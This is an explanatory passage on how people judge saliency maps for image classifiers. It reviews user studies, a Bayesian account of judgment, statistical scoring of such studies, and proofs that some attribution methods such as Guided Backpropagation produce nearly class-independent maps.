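$$\frac{P(A \mid e, x)}{P(B \mid e, x)} = \frac{P(A \mid x)}{P(B \mid x)}\, \exp\left[\lambda (s_A - s_B)\right]$$

Only the difference between the two similarities affects the judgment. If a map resembles both imagined maps equally, the judge keeps their original opinion, however crisp the map is.

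### A train, its rails and a horse

In a made-up example, a photograph shows a train passing a horse. The options are "train" and "horse", and the model answered "train". Without a map, 40% of people guess the model's answer correctly. The table divides the photograph into four equal regions and gives the average drawing for each class, along with two possible saliency maps.

| Region | Drawing for "train" | Drawing for "horse" | Map on the train | Map on the rails |
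|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.2 |
| Rails | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Horse | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Grass | 0 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.4 |

The map on the train has a similarity of 0.98 to the "train" drawing and 0 to the "horse" drawing. If $\lambda$ is 3, the map multiplies the odds of answering "train" by about 19, from 40:60 to about 12.6:1, so the theory predicts that 93% of people will answer "train".

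The map on the rails has similarities of only 0.36 and 0.07. It multiplies the odds by about 2.4, and 61% of people answer "train".

If the model recognises trains by their rails, the map on the rails is the faithful one, but people identify the class far more accurately from the other map. The formula doesn't include what the model computed, so a map on the expected object is easy to read even if the model used something else.

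### Eighty-nine photographs and a drawing experiment

Yang, Folke and Shafto tested the theory on 89 photographs, of which a ResNet-50 network had classified 30 correctly and 59 wrongly. Participants judged which of two labels, the true one or a wrong one, the network had picked. Excluding those who answered too fast, 41 people did this without a saliency map and 46 did it with one.

To make the maps, the researchers covered each photograph with 1,000 random smooth masks, one at a time. For each masked version, they recorded the probability that the network gave its chosen class. They then averaged the masks, giving more weight to those that produced a high probability.

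Other participants supplied the expected regions by drawing on a blurred copy of each photograph. For the true label, 65 people were told to enclose the object. For the wrong label, 72 people were told to enclose "the critical regions you believe the robot attended to". The "explanation people would give" for the true label was therefore an outline of the object rather than a guess about what the robot attended to.

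The researchers also excluded people whose drawings differed greatly from the average, which removed 95 of the 160 who drew for the true label. They had planned a stricter cut-off and relaxed it after collecting the data, but the conclusions were the same with either cut-off.

The averages in the next table follow from the coefficients of their regression. They show how often people's answers matched the network's.

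| Photographs | No map | With map |
|---|---|---|
| Network wrong (59) | 33% | 47% |
| Network right (30) | 86% | 83% |

Without a map, people expected the network to be right 73% of the time, though it was right on only 34% of these photographs. The maps helped them notice mistakes. In one example, a map moved people from "toaster" to "quill", the network's actual answer. But even with maps, people matched the network's wrong answers slightly less often than a coin toss would have. On 33 of the 89 photographs, they did worse with the map than without it.

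The maps' overall benefit also depends on the fact that an unusually high share of the network's answers were wrong. The maps made people 14 points better at predicting the network's answer when it was wrong, but three points worse when it was right. These effects would cancel out if the network were right about 82% of the time. If it were more accurate than that, the maps would make people slightly worse overall. The 82% figure is rough because the three-point loss is too small to distinguish from zero.

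*Mitigating belief projection in explainable artificial intelligence via Bayesian Teaching* (Yang, Vong and colleagues, 2021) had found a similar pattern when people saw both maps and example photographs. Agreement with the network's mistakes rose from 32.5% to 44.0%, while agreement with its correct answers fell from 85.3% to 78.9%. The results did not differ significantly between maps drawn as coloured overlays and maps that blurred the unimportant parts. In a related experiment, *Explainable AI for Natural Adversarial Images* (Folke, Li and colleagues, 2021) found that maps helped people catch errors more than examples did. These experiments come from the same research group, so they aren't independent confirmation.

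### How well the theory fits

Across photographs, the theory's predictions had a rank correlation of 0.86 with people's actual agreement with the network. Much of that correlation probably comes from the prior, so it is weaker evidence than it appears that people compare maps as the theory describes. The researchers took the prior from the answers of people who saw no map, and those answers already separate the photographs the network got right from most of those it got wrong.

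A better test compares the theory's predictions with those of the prior alone, which ignores the map. On photographs left out of the fitting, the theory's mean squared error was lower by 0.014 (95% confidence interval 0.004 to 0.024). Replacing cosine similarity with a plain sum of pixel differences reduced that gain by 0.005, or roughly a third. A version in which the likelihood didn't fall steadily with dissimilarity did no better than the prior alone.

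So people seem to compare the map with something like their own drawing, although exactly how they judge similarity is less certain. The theory also depends on class names, because people can't imagine a map for "class 2", so it doesn't explain how people in HIVE often found the predicted class's map when the names were withheld.

The same reasoning should apply to the naming task, where the prior would be the judge's preference for people or large objects. Yang, Folke and Shafto didn't test this.

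### Grad-CAM looks more focused than it should

Researchers can check whether real attribution methods gain from matching expectations if they know which regions a network used. Draelos and Carin had such a case in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks* (2020). Their method, HiResCAM, differs from Grad-CAM in one step. Grad-CAM averages the derivatives over each feature map before multiplying. HiResCAM multiplies each cell by its own derivative:

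$$L^c_{\text{HiResCAM}} = \sum_k \frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k} \odot A^k$$

Suppose a feature map has the value 3 in both of its cells, and the derivatives are 1 on the left and −0.6 on the right. HiResCAM gives 3 and −1.8. Grad-CAM averages the derivatives to 0.2 and gives 0.6 for both cells, so it highlights the right-hand cell even though that cell lowered the score.

Draelos and Carin prove that HiResCAM is exact for networks with a single fully connected layer after the last feature maps. The cells of its map then add up to the class score, apart from a constant. Grad-CAM has this guarantee only if the network also averages each feature map before that layer, as standard ResNets do. Both methods then give the same map as CAM. The criticism therefore shouldn't apply to ordinary Grad-CAM maps from the last layer of a ResNet-50, such as those in HIVE. Draelos and Carin used modified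 networks without the averaging step so that the methods would differ.

They then had 42 Mechanical Turk workers compare the two methods' maps for 250 image-class pairs from PASCAL VOC 2012. The workers knew the class but not which method had made which map, and they said which highlight was bigger, which was smoother or rounder, and which was more focused on the named object. Five workers answered all three questions for each pair, giving 3,750 answers.

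Workers more often judged Grad-CAM the more focused method for 18 of the 20 classes, and the smoother one for all 20. The table compares their answers about focus with the measured overlap between each method's maps and the object's outline. The overlap figures cover the whole validation set and use the brightness threshold that worked best for each method.

| Class | Grad-CAM more focused | HiResCAM more focused | Grad-CAM overlap | HiResCAM overlap |
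|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sofa | 80% | 13% | 36.3% | 28.3% |
| Person | 65% | 22% | 29.4% | 23.5% |
| Train | 62% | 16% | 41.5% | 43.0% |
| Aeroplane | 60% | 14% | 36.0% | 36.0% |
| Dog | 53% | 26% | 38.0% | 38.5% |
| Potted plant | 40% | 45% | 19.5% | 15.0% |
| Bus | 38% | 47% | 48.3% | 45.6% |

The rest of the answers were "similar". For trains, aeroplanes and dogs, workers clearly favoured Grad-CAM even though its maps overlapped the object no better. Workers may have given more weight to smoothness than accuracy, since a round patch over a dog looks more deliberate than a ragged one. The results for plants and buses could be due to chance, as each class had only about 60 answers on average.

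In these networks, people thought the less accurate account of the computation fitted the object better. This agrees with the theory's warning, but the workers already knew the class, as in the Grad-CAM++ vote.

Draelos and Carin don't take the vote as evidence that Grad-CAM is a good explanation. They argue that we must not judge whether an explanation is correct by its overlap with an object, and that asking people how well a map fits the object is the same mistake. As in the earlier boat example, a correct map can miss the object. In one of their examples, Grad-CAM makes it look as if the model predicted "potted plant" from the plant alone, while HiResCAM shows that it also used other parts of the photograph.

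Grad-CAM's errors don't always move the highlighting towards the expected object, though. On chest scans, it highlighted the heart and the body wall for two lung findings, while HiResCAM highlighted the lungs. A doctor would probably have found HiResCAM's faithful map easier to accept.

*Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a case study on breast MRI, likewise concludes from earlier work that visual inspection isn't enough to judge faithfulness.

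### The word "cab" under a picture of a cab

A more direct test is to ask people what the model relied on. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues did this in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017), which introduced TCAV, a method that measures how much a concept such as "striped" affects a class score. They wrote captions on photographs of zebras, cabs and cucumbers, and trained four networks with different shares of wrong captions. They then tested each network on photographs without captions, and took high accuracy as a sign that the network relied on the picture.

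Fifty Mechanical Turk workers each saw saliency maps from one of two of these networks. One network had trained with captions that were always right, the other with random words. Each worker completed six rounds, one for each combination of the three classes and two attribution methods, Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad. In each round, they looked at four photographs with their maps and rated how important the picture and the caption were to the network.

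Workers could tell from the maps which of the two was more important 52% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Counting each worker's six rounds as separate judgements gives 300 judgements and a standard error of about three percentage points. The result is therefore consistent with a small real effect, but not one large enough to be useful. Workers were about as likely to be highly confident when they were wrong as when they were right.

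For cabs, both networks relied more on the picture than on the caption. Workers thought the caption mattered more to the network trained with correct captions, and saw no clear difference between picture and caption for the other network. Their mistakes may be largely due to the maps, since even the researchers found it unclear from them whether the picture or the caption mattered more. Whenever one method's maps led workers to the right answer, the other method's maps didn't.

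A naming task would not have revealed this failure. When the caption is right, the cab and the word "cab" indicate the same class, so judges could name "cab" correctly every time without knowing whether the network had learned to recognise cabs or their captions.

The evidence about what the networks relied on has a weakness too. High accuracy without captions shows that a network can classify images from the picture alone, but it may still use the caption when there is one, so a map that highlights the caption could be faithful. This is a problem mainly for the network trained with correct captions, because the other network's captions were random words, which gave it nothing to learn from. The workers' failure to see that this other network used the picture of the cab is therefore the more convincing result.

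### Paintings and abstract classes

In all these studies, people broadly knew what the object looked like. *On the Explainability of Vision–Language Models in Art History* (Schneider, 2026) included classes for which that is less clear. Its 33 participants, recruited from students at two German universities, viewed seven artworks with two target classes each. They marked the regions relevant to a named class, then ranked seven attribution methods by how well their maps matched those regions. This is similar to the comparison in the theory, except that participants made it explicitly.

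The maps explained CLIP, a vision-language model. Participants gave the highest average ranks to LeGrad, ScoreCAM and CLIP Surgery, which was designed for CLIP. They ranked Grad-CAM and its relatives Grad-CAM++ and LayerCAM near the bottom. LeGrad's maps came from a different version of CLIP than the others, so its high rank may be partly due to that version rather than the method.

Schneider measured agreement between participants with Kendall's $W$, which is 0 when their rankings have nothing in common and 1 when they are identical. $W$ was 0.83 for the flowers in Monet's *Japanese Footbridge*, 0.71 for the snake in Franz von Stuck's *Adam and Eve*, and 0.62 for "left foot" in Ingres's *Oedipus and the Sphinx*. Agreement was low for "lustful" in a portrait of a musician and for "Sphinx" in the Ingres painting.

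Abstract classes were therefore harder in that people agreed less about which maps were good. Schneider didn't test whether they were also harder to name. Participants may also disagree about a ranking because all seven maps are equally poor. The Sphinx is an odd example of an abstract class, since the painting shows a sphinx.

Concrete classes caused a different problem when participants expected the wrong region. In Botticelli's *Lamentation*, many marked other mourning women as the Virgin Mary. In a painting of a goldsmith's shop, they marked a woman's belt far more often than the red wedding girdle that hangs over the ledge. A map that correctly highlighted the girdle would have looked wrong to them. For "thief" in a crucifixion scene, the problem may be the model rather than the participants. The methods gave inconsistent maps, and Schneider suspects that CLIP has no stable visual concept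 of a thief.

The theory predicts that people could often name an abstract class by elimination when the other class has a clear region, even if no two of them agreed on what a map for the abstract class should show. A naming task could test this. For example, the portrait of the musician has the target classes "lustful" and "sheet music". Suppose people's average drawing for "lustful" spreads almost evenly over four equal regions, while their average drawing for "sheet music" covers only one. A map confined to the sheet music has a similarity of 1 with the "sheet music" drawing and about 0.5 with the "lustful" drawing. A map confined to the musician's face has a similarity of 0 with the "sheet music" drawing and about 0.5 with the "lustful" drawing, so people could often name "lustful" correctly. If both classes were abstract and neither had a clear region, people would have little basis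 for choosing.

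## Scoring the answers and comparing methods

A judge who names "lustful" by ruling out "sheet music" gets the same mark as one who recognises it on sight, because most studies only count right answers. The usual score is identification accuracy, the share of answers that give the class in question or pick out its map. An accuracy of 50% is what guessing achieves with two options, but with four it is twice the chance level. The chance-corrected score puts both on one scale:

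$$\text{corrected score} = \frac{\text{accuracy} - \text{chance}}{1 - \text{chance}}$$

The corrected score is 0 for guessing, 1 for a perfect result and negative for anything worse than guessing. The formula comes from assuming that a judge can read a share $r$ of the maps and guesses blindly on the rest. Accuracy is then $r + (1-r) \times \text{chance}$, and solving for $r$ gives the corrected score.

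Real judges don't always fit this model. A judge who can rule out two of four options and guesses between the other two will be right half the time. That judge's corrected score is 33%, even though they never knew the answer.

The formula also assumes that people would score at chance without the map. In the output-prediction experiment by Yang, Folke and Shafto, people who saw no map matched the network's correct answers 86% of the time, which is 72% after correcting for chance. In a task like that, the no-map score should replace chance in the formula. People who saw a map matched 83% of the correct answers, which is 66% when corrected for chance but −21% when corrected for the no-map score.

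### Two methods with the same accuracy

A confusion table has one row for each target class and one column for each answer. In this made-up example, judges see 100 "person" maps and 100 "horse" maps from each of two methods.

| Target class | Method A: "person" | Method A: "horse" | Method B: "person" | Method B: "horse" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 60 | 40 | 95 | 5 |
| Horse | 40 | 60 | 75 | 25 |

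Both methods have an accuracy of 60% and a corrected score of 20%, but with method B people answer "person" 170 times out of 200. The average doesn't show this preference or how well people can tell the classes apart.

Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to separate what people perceive from what they like to answer, has a measure for this:

$$d' = z(H) - z(F)$$

Here $H$ is the share of "person" maps that people call "person", $F$ is the share of "horse" maps that they call "person", and $z$ converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve. The result is 0.51 for method A and 0.97 for method B. If the bell-curve assumption holds, judges with no preference would score about 69% with method B. Method B's maps are more informative, but the preference for "person" cancelled out that advantage.

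"Not sure" replies need their own column because how they are counted can decide which method scores higher. For example, method A might get 45 right answers, 5 wrong ones and 50 "not sure" replies, while method B gets 70 right and 30 wrong. Method B scores higher if "not sure" counts as wrong (70% to 45%), but method A scores higher if those replies are left out (90% to 70%).

An average over many classes can also hide complete failures. Müller found that people shown saliency maps tended to do better than random guessing, but every study she discusses on this point had at least one condition in which they did not. In one study, people were at chance for some objects, and in another, they were at chance for the network's correct predictions.

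### How certain is 61.23%?

If $n$ answers are independent and guessing is right half the time, the standard error of the accuracy is $\sqrt{0.5 \times 0.5 / n}$. For the 810 answers per technique in the Grad-CAM naming experiment, it is about 1.8 percentage points.

The answers weren't independent, because nine people judged each map. In the extreme case where the nine always agree, each technique has only 90 independent results, and the standard error rises to 5.3 points. The table shows how many standard errors each score is from 50%, using the journal version's figures.

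| Technique | Right answers out of 810 | Distance from chance, independent answers | Distance from chance, nine always agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guided Grad-CAM | 496 | +6.4 | +2.1 |
| Deconvolution Grad-CAM | 489 | +5.9 | +2.0 |
| Deconvolution | 432 | +1.9 | +0.6 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 360 | −3.2 | −1.1 |

A result is usually called statistically significant if it is at least about two standard errors from chance. Guided Grad-CAM's score meets this threshold whether or not the nine people judged more or less independently, but the puzzling below-chance score for Guided Backpropagation meets it only if they did.

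The truth lies somewhere between the two columns. Neither 496 nor 489 is a multiple of nine, so people can't have agreed on every map from the two Grad-CAM techniques. For partial agreement, the variance grows by a factor called the design effect:

$$1 + (m - 1)\rho$$

Here $m$ is the number of answers per map, and $\rho$ is the correlation between two answers to the same map. With $m = 9$ and $\rho = 0.2$, the factor is 2.6 and the standard error is 2.8 points. Guided Grad-CAM would then be 4.0 standard errors above chance and Guided Backpropagation 2.0 below. Selvaraju and colleagues give no error bars, and the percentages alone are not enough to calculate $\rho$.

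Agreement among the nine people makes a score less certain when it comes from the maps themselves or when each photograph has only one target. If both categories in each photograph are targets, a preference for the rider that all nine share raises the score for one target and lowers it equally for the other, so it adds no uncertainty.

### Differences between judges

Answers from the same person also tend to be alike, as the results in HIVE show. Kim and colleagues report how much accuracy varied between the 50 participants in each study. For Grad-CAM on correctly classified birds, the average was 71.2% and the standard deviation was 33.3 points. Each person saw only five such photographs, so chance alone would cause some spread, but if all 50 people were equally able and answered independently, the standard deviation would be only about 20 points.

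If instead 62% of the participants could read every map and the others guessed, the average would still be 71.2%, but the standard deviation would be 38. The real standard deviation is closer to this second case. Apparently only some people had found a way to read the maps, perhaps by choosing the brightest one. Part of the spread may also come from the photographs, since different groups saw different sets.

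On the misclassified birds, people found the true class 26.4% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 19.8 points across people. If everyone were equally able, chance alone would produce a standard deviation of 19.7 points, so these results show no sign of a minority who could do the task.

Allowing for these differences between people raises the standard error of the 71.2% from 2.9 points to 4.7. Five people shared each set of photographs. If everyone with the same set had scored the same, the standard error would be 10.5 points, but the result would still be more than four standard errors above chance.

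### More judges or more photographs

Bilgiç and colleagues recruited 200 people for their two-object study and showed 31 heatmaps, one of them an attention check that 98% passed. If everyone saw the same number, that leaves about 5,900 scored answers, but they concern only 50 photographs. If answers about the same photograph had a correlation of 0.2, the full set would give as much information as about 240 independent answers. Adding participants could not raise that number above 250, but doubling the number of photographs would roughly double it.

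Participants learned the right class after each answer, so they could get better at reading heatmaps as they went. The methods can still be compared fairly if their order is random, but the average score describes people with some training.

A mixed-effects model can deal with people and photographs at once. It treats the workers and photographs in the study as samples from larger populations, and estimates how much each population varies. For a two-category naming task, a simple version is

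$$z\big[P(\text{judge names the larger object})\big] = b + d_m\, t + u_i + v_j$$

The value of $t$ is $+\tfrac12$ if the larger object is the target and $-\tfrac12$ if it isn't. The general preference for large objects is $b$, and $u_i$ and $v_j$ adjust it for worker $i$ and photograph $j$. The term $d_m$ measures how strongly the maps of technique $m$ move people towards the right class. It is the same quantity as $d'$ in the confusion-table example.

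A fuller version would also let $d_m$ vary across photographs and people, because a technique may work better for some than for others. Leaving out this variation makes the error bars too small. Including it would help estimate how the techniques would compare with new workers and new photographs, which matters to a reader choosing a method.

The model needs every individual answer, with a record of who gave it and for which map. It also needs both categories in each photograph as targets. With only one target per photograph, it would be hard to tell whether people answered "horse" because the map marked the horse or because they would have noticed it anyway.

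Only 52.9% of the studies in Müller's review reported any statistical analysis of how people performed, even counting those that merely stated in words whether a difference was significant.

### Scores across studies

For the map-choice studies, the table gives accuracy at finding the true class. The *MorphoSHAP* scores assume a chance level of 25%, but the real chance level could be lower because the study had a "Not sure" button.

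| Study | Task | Options | Method | Accuracy | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selvaraju and colleagues | Naming, photograph hidden | 2 | Guided Grad-CAM | 61.2% | 22% |
| | | | Deconvolution Grad-CAM | 60.4% | 21% |
| | | | Deconvolution | 53.3% | 7% |
| | | | Guided Backpropagation | 44.4% | −11% |
| Samuel and colleagues | Map choice, animals | 4 | Grad-CAM | 43.9% | 25% |
| | | | Contrastive Excitation Backprop | 35.8% | 14% |
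| | | | Plain gradients | 31.7% | 9% |
| | | | FullGrad | 23.7% | −2% |
| | | | Integrated Gradients | 22.2% | −4% |
| Kim and colleagues | Map choice, birds, network right | 4 | Grad-CAM | 71.2% | 62% |
| | | | BagNet | 45.6% | 27% |
| | Map choice, birds, network wrong | 4 | Grad-CAM | 26.4% | 2% |
| | | | BagNet | 32.0% | 9% |
| | Map choice, ImageNet, network right | 4 | Grad-CAM | 51.2% | 35% |
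| | | | BagNet | 38.4% | 18% |
| *MorphoSHAP* | Naming the object in a masked photograph | 4 and "Not sure" | Grad-CAM | 91.7% | 89% |
| | | | MorphoSHAP | 89.7% | 86% |
| | | | ShapBPT | 85.6% | 81% |
| | | | PartitionSHAP | 81.6% | 75% |

Sorting this table by its last column would be misleading, because the task and the photographs make a larger difference than the method does. Grad-CAM alone ranges from 2% to 89%, while the best and worst methods within any one block are at most 34 points apart. PartitionSHAP scores 53 points higher than Guided Grad-CAM, but nobody has compared them on the same task.

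The correction for chance adjusts only for the number of options, not for how alike the options are, whether judges could see the photograph, or whether they could compare the brightness of several maps. The last block measures only whether people recognised the object.

### Does the task matter more than the method?

Müller similarly concluded in her review that the effects of saliency maps depended strongly on people's task and surprisingly little on how the maps were made. Maps helped fairly reliably when people had to discover that a network relied on something it shouldn't, but rarely when people had to classify images themselves.

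Her figures can't show how much the task matters, because few of the studies gave people more than one task, while 79.4% varied the explanation method. Different methods led to different human performance in just over half of the studies, and no other factor had an effect in as many, but this doesn't show that the method matters more than the task.

Tasks with the same instructions can still require different things of people. In the leaf and fox experiments, which Colin and colleagues published in 2022, people had to predict a network's output. Maps helped them with the leaves but not with the foxes. Maps also helped in a third experiment with the same instructions, where the network had a bias to discover. The photographs also differed between the experiments, so the comparison isn't a clean test of the task either.

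The same problem affects the whole review, because studies with different tasks usually also have different networks, images and participants. Müller counts how many studies report an effect, not how large it was, and she didn't exclude studies for poor methods. She also had to infer what each task required of people, and acknowledges that two tasks with the same structure could end up in different groups. Her review is good evidence that results don't carry over from one task to another, but weaker evidence about how much of the variation is due to the task itself.

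Differences between attribution methods were most prominent when people had to classify an image from only the parts that a method had selected. Müller includes the Grad-CAM naming experiment in this group of tasks. She adds that classifying such restricted images is not much like how people would use saliency maps in practice.

In other tasks, even badly distorted maps usually didn't hurt people's performance. If people estimate the age of a face equally well with a proper map and a distorted one, they probably aren't using the map, and we can't use their accuracy to tell which attribution method is better. Including some deliberately misplaced maps would be an easy way to check this before ranking the methods.

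### Rankings within a study

Comparisons within a block of the table are more reliable, though many of the gaps are small. In the Grad-CAM experiment, adding the heatmap to Guided Backpropagation gave a gain of 16.8 points. That is 6.9 standard errors if all answers were independent, but 2.3 if the nine people always agreed and results for the two techniques were unrelated. The gain for Deconvolution is less certain, at 2.9 standard errors in the first case and 1.0 in the second. Deconvolution's lead over Guided Backpropagation is 3.6 standard errors in the first case and 1.2 in the second, so the strength of the evidence that it is more class-discriminative depends on how independently people judged.

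For the animal photographs, Grad-CAM's lead of 8.1 points over Contrastive Excitation Backprop would be 2.3 standard errors if each method had 400 independent answers, and fewer if the answers were clustered. Its first place is therefore likely but not certain. Samuel and colleagues compared nine methods, which makes 36 pairs. At the usual 5% threshold, one or two pairs would appear to differ even if all nine were equally good.

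HIVE's larger gaps are less likely to be due to chance. With the spread between participants taken into account, Grad-CAM leads BagNet by 4.2 standard errors on correctly classified birds and by 2.4 on correctly classified ImageNet photographs. BagNet leads on misclassified birds, but by only 1.4 standard errors.

*MorphoSHAP* describes its 976 trials as independent, but they came from about 43 people and 150 photographs. Grad-CAM's lead over PartitionSHAP, the clearest gap in that study, would probably be less decisive if the analysis accounted for differences in skill between participants.

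## Why some methods give nearly the same map for every class

Guided Backpropagation and Deconvolution maps look nearly identical whichever class they explain, and people asked to name the class from them did about as well as if they had guessed. Both methods start from the score of one class, so the information about the class must get lost between the score and the pixels. Two theoretical papers trace this loss to the removal of negative signals.

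### Which signals pass a ReLU

An attribution method makes a pixel map by putting a 1 at the target class and a 0 at every other class, then working backwards through the layers to the image. Simonyan and colleagues showed that Deconvolution does this the same way as plain gradients except at the ReLUs, which replace negative numbers with zero when the network processes an image.

Let $y$ be the number that entered a ReLU on the way forward, and $R$ the signal that reaches it from above on the way back. The expression $\mathbb{1}[y>0]$ is 1 if $y$ was positive and 0 otherwise. The three methods pass these signals further down:

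$$T_{\text{gradient}} = \mathbb{1}[y>0]\,R \qquad T_{\text{Deconvolution}} = \max(R,0) \qquad T_{\text{Guided}} = \mathbb{1}[y>0]\,\max(R,0)$$

Plain gradients block the signal wherever the ReLU was off. Deconvolution instead blocks negative signals, whether the ReLU was on or off. Guided Backpropagation blocks the signal in both cases, as this example with four units shows.

| Unit | $y$ | $R$ | Plain gradient | Deconvolution | Guided Backpropagation |
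|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 3 | −0.4 | −0.4 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | −1 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 | 0 |
| 4 | −2 | −0.6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Zeiler and Fergus and Springenberg and colleagues had sensible reasons for blocking negative signals. Zeiler and Fergus argued that feature maps are never negative after a ReLU, so a reconstruction of them shouldn't be either. Springenberg and colleagues wanted to leave out units that lower the activation they were visualising. Both wanted a clear picture of what a unit responds to, but the evidence against each class also matters for telling a cat from a dog.

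A single ReLU doesn't remove the class information. If the four signals for "dog" had the opposite signs, Guided Backpropagation would pass 0.4 through unit 2 and nothing through unit 1. The class information fades only when the method adds up many such non-negative signals.

Implementations also differ in where they apply these rules. *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (2020) describes two variants of Deconvolution and Guided Backpropagation. One applies the altered rule at every ReLU, and the other applies it only in the convolutional layers.

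### Getting the photograph back

*A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations* (Nie, Zhang and Patel, 2018) proves that Guided Backpropagation can return approximately the input image, whatever the target class. The proof is for a small, untrained network with random weights. The network has one convolutional layer, a ReLU and a dense layer, which connects every unit to every class.

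Take one small patch $y$ of the image. Filter $i$ has the weights $w_i$ and fires if $w_i \cdot y$ is positive. Let $V_i^c$ be the weight that connects this filter, at this patch, to class $c$. With $N$ filters, Guided Backpropagation gives the patch

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \max(V_i^c, 0)\; \mathbb{1}[w_i \cdot y > 0]\; w_i \;\approx\; \text{constant} \times \frac{y}{\lVert y \rVert}$$

Only filters that fired remain in the sum, and each resembles the patch to some extent. The rest of each filter's content is random and cancels out over many filters. The method has dropped the negative class weights, so it adds all the remaining filters and subtracts none. For another target class, it would add different filters, but these also resemble the patch and have nearly the same average.

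Plain gradients keep the negative class weights, so about half of the patch-like filters count negatively and the result is noise. Deconvolution drops the negative weights but includes filters that never fired. These filters point in every direction, so deconvolution also produces noise in this network.

Deconvolution needs max-pooling, a step that keeps only the largest value in each small window. On the way back, the signal goes only to the position of that value, which usually belongs to a filter that fired. Pooling therefore mostly blocks the signal to filters that did not fire, which Deconvolution's own rule does not do. It does this imperfectly, which Nie and colleagues think might explain the odd textures in Deconvolution maps. Springenberg and colleagues had already found that, in their network without pooling, Deconvolution gave no recognisable structure for the higher layers, while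 Guided Backpropagation worked well.

The proof assumes that the weights are drawn independently at random from a bell curve centred on zero. It also requires many filters, with the number depending on their size. For filters of 3 by 3 pixels and three colour channels, Nie and colleagues estimate that about 1,000 are enough to bring the error below 0.1. If every filter covered the whole image, the number would be impractically large. When they tried 70,000 such units on a 64-by-64 image, the picture was still worse than the one from a convolutional layer with 64 filters.

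They argue that depth matters less, because extra random layers barely change the result. In a VGG-16 with random weights, both Guided Backpropagation and Deconvolution reproduced the photograph in fine detail.

### What changes after training

The assumption of random weights doesn't hold for trained networks, and for these Nie and colleagues offer an argument rather than a proof. Trained filters respond to particular patterns, such as edges, so patches without those patterns drop out. The map therefore recovers only part of the photograph and looks like a clean drawing of it.

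If each unit in the first dense layer sends back almost the same picture, any sum of those pictures with non-negative weights will also look almost the same, whatever the class. As evidence that the units do this, Nie and colleagues show that two randomly picked units in VGG-16 have very similar distributions of weights. This is the weakest step in the argument, because two units can have the same distribution and still connect strongly to different features.

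Their experiments on the trained network are more convincing. For each of 10,000 ImageNet photographs, they made maps for two random classes and measured the distance between the maps. The average distance was much larger for plain gradients than for Guided Backpropagation or Deconvolution. They also altered a photograph of a panda very slightly so that VGG-16 classified it as a busby, a tall fur hat. The plain-gradient map changed substantially, but the maps from the other two methods hardly changed.

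Another experiment gave the dense layers random weights and kept the trained convolutional layers. The Guided Backpropagation map stayed almost the same. The map therefore depends on which patterns the network's filters respond to, but hardly at all on the layers that turn those patterns into a decision.

### How two classes merge

Leon Sixt, who had pointed out an error in the proof of Nie and colleagues' theorem, later studied a wider group of methods. Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019), in *When Explanations Lie*, examined methods that replace the gradient with a rule of their own. A common one is the $z^+$ rule, which divides a unit's share of the class score among the units below it, in proportion to their positive contributions:

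$$r_j = \sum_i \frac{[w_{ij} h_j]^+}{\sum_k [w_{ik} h_k]^+}\; r_i$$

Here $r_i$ is the share of unit $i$, $h_j$ is the activity of unit $j$ in the layer below, $w_{ij}$ is the weight between them, and $[\cdot]^+$ sets negative values to zero.

For a given photograph, the fractions don't depend on the target class. Each layer is therefore a fixed matrix without negative entries, and the map is the product of all these matrices applied to a starting vector for the class. In a toy network with two units per layer, every layer could have the matrix

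$$M = \begin{bmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 1 & 2 \end{bmatrix}$$

Each unit sends two parts of its signal to the unit directly below and one part to that unit's neighbour. The starting vector is (1, 0) for "cat" and (0, 1) for "dog". The last column gives the cosine similarity of the two results.

| Steps | "cat" | "dog" | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 0 |
| 1 | (2, 1) | (1, 2) | 0.80 |
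| 2 | (5, 4) | (4, 5) | 0.976 |
| 3 | (14, 13) | (13, 14) | 0.997 |
| 4 | (41, 40) | (40, 41) | 0.9997 |

With the brightest cell scaled to 1, the "cat" map is now (1, 0.976) and the "dog" map is (0.976, 1), a difference too small to see.

After four steps, the combined matrix has the columns (41, 40) and (40, 41), which are almost proportional. If they were exactly proportional, the matrix would have rank one, and every starting vector would lead to a multiple of the same map. The class could then change only the map's sign or overall brightness, and scaling the map for display removes differences in overall brightness.

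Without negative entries, each further matrix can only blend the columns of the product so far, so their directions move closer together. Subtraction can separate them again. Four steps with the matrix

$$\begin{bmatrix} 2 & -1 \\ -1 & 2 \end{bmatrix}$$

turn (41, 40) into (81, 0), which points the same way as the original "cat" vector.

Sixt and colleagues proved that an infinite product of non-negative matrices approaches rank one if the matrices converge to a limit with no all-zero column and no two columns at right angles. Multiplying repeatedly by the identity matrix, for example, leaves (1, 0) and (0, 1) unchanged, so they never approach the same direction.

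Real networks have a limited number of layers, and convolutions mix only neighbouring positions, or none at all if the filters are 1 by 1 pixel. The theorem therefore shows what the maps converge towards, but not how close they get. In simulations with random non-negative matrices of roughly the same sizes as VGG-16's, the directions became identical to within the computer's precision after seven steps.

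### Affected and exempt methods

Sixt and colleagues tested real networks on 200 ImageNet photographs. They started the backward pass from random vectors and measured how closely the results aligned. They also compared the map for the true class with the map for a random one, using a similarity index on which 1 means the pictures are identical. Affected methods scored close to 1, and the other methods scored between 0.4 and 0.8.

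| Methods | What goes backwards | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Excitation Backprop, Deep Taylor Decomposition, Layer-wise Relevance Propagation (LRP) with positive shares only | Positive shares | Affected; the theorem applies |
| PatternAttribution | Signals weighted by estimated patterns in the data | Affected in tests; no full proof |
| Deconvolution, Guided Backpropagation, RectGrad | Gradients without their negative part | Affected in tests; the theorem doesn't apply |
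| DeepLIFT | Positive and negative shares that influence each other | Exempt in tests |
| SmoothGrad, Integrated Gradients | True gradients, averaged | Exempt by argument |
| CAM, Grad-CAM | Feature maps of the last convolutional layer, with class weights | Exempt by argument |
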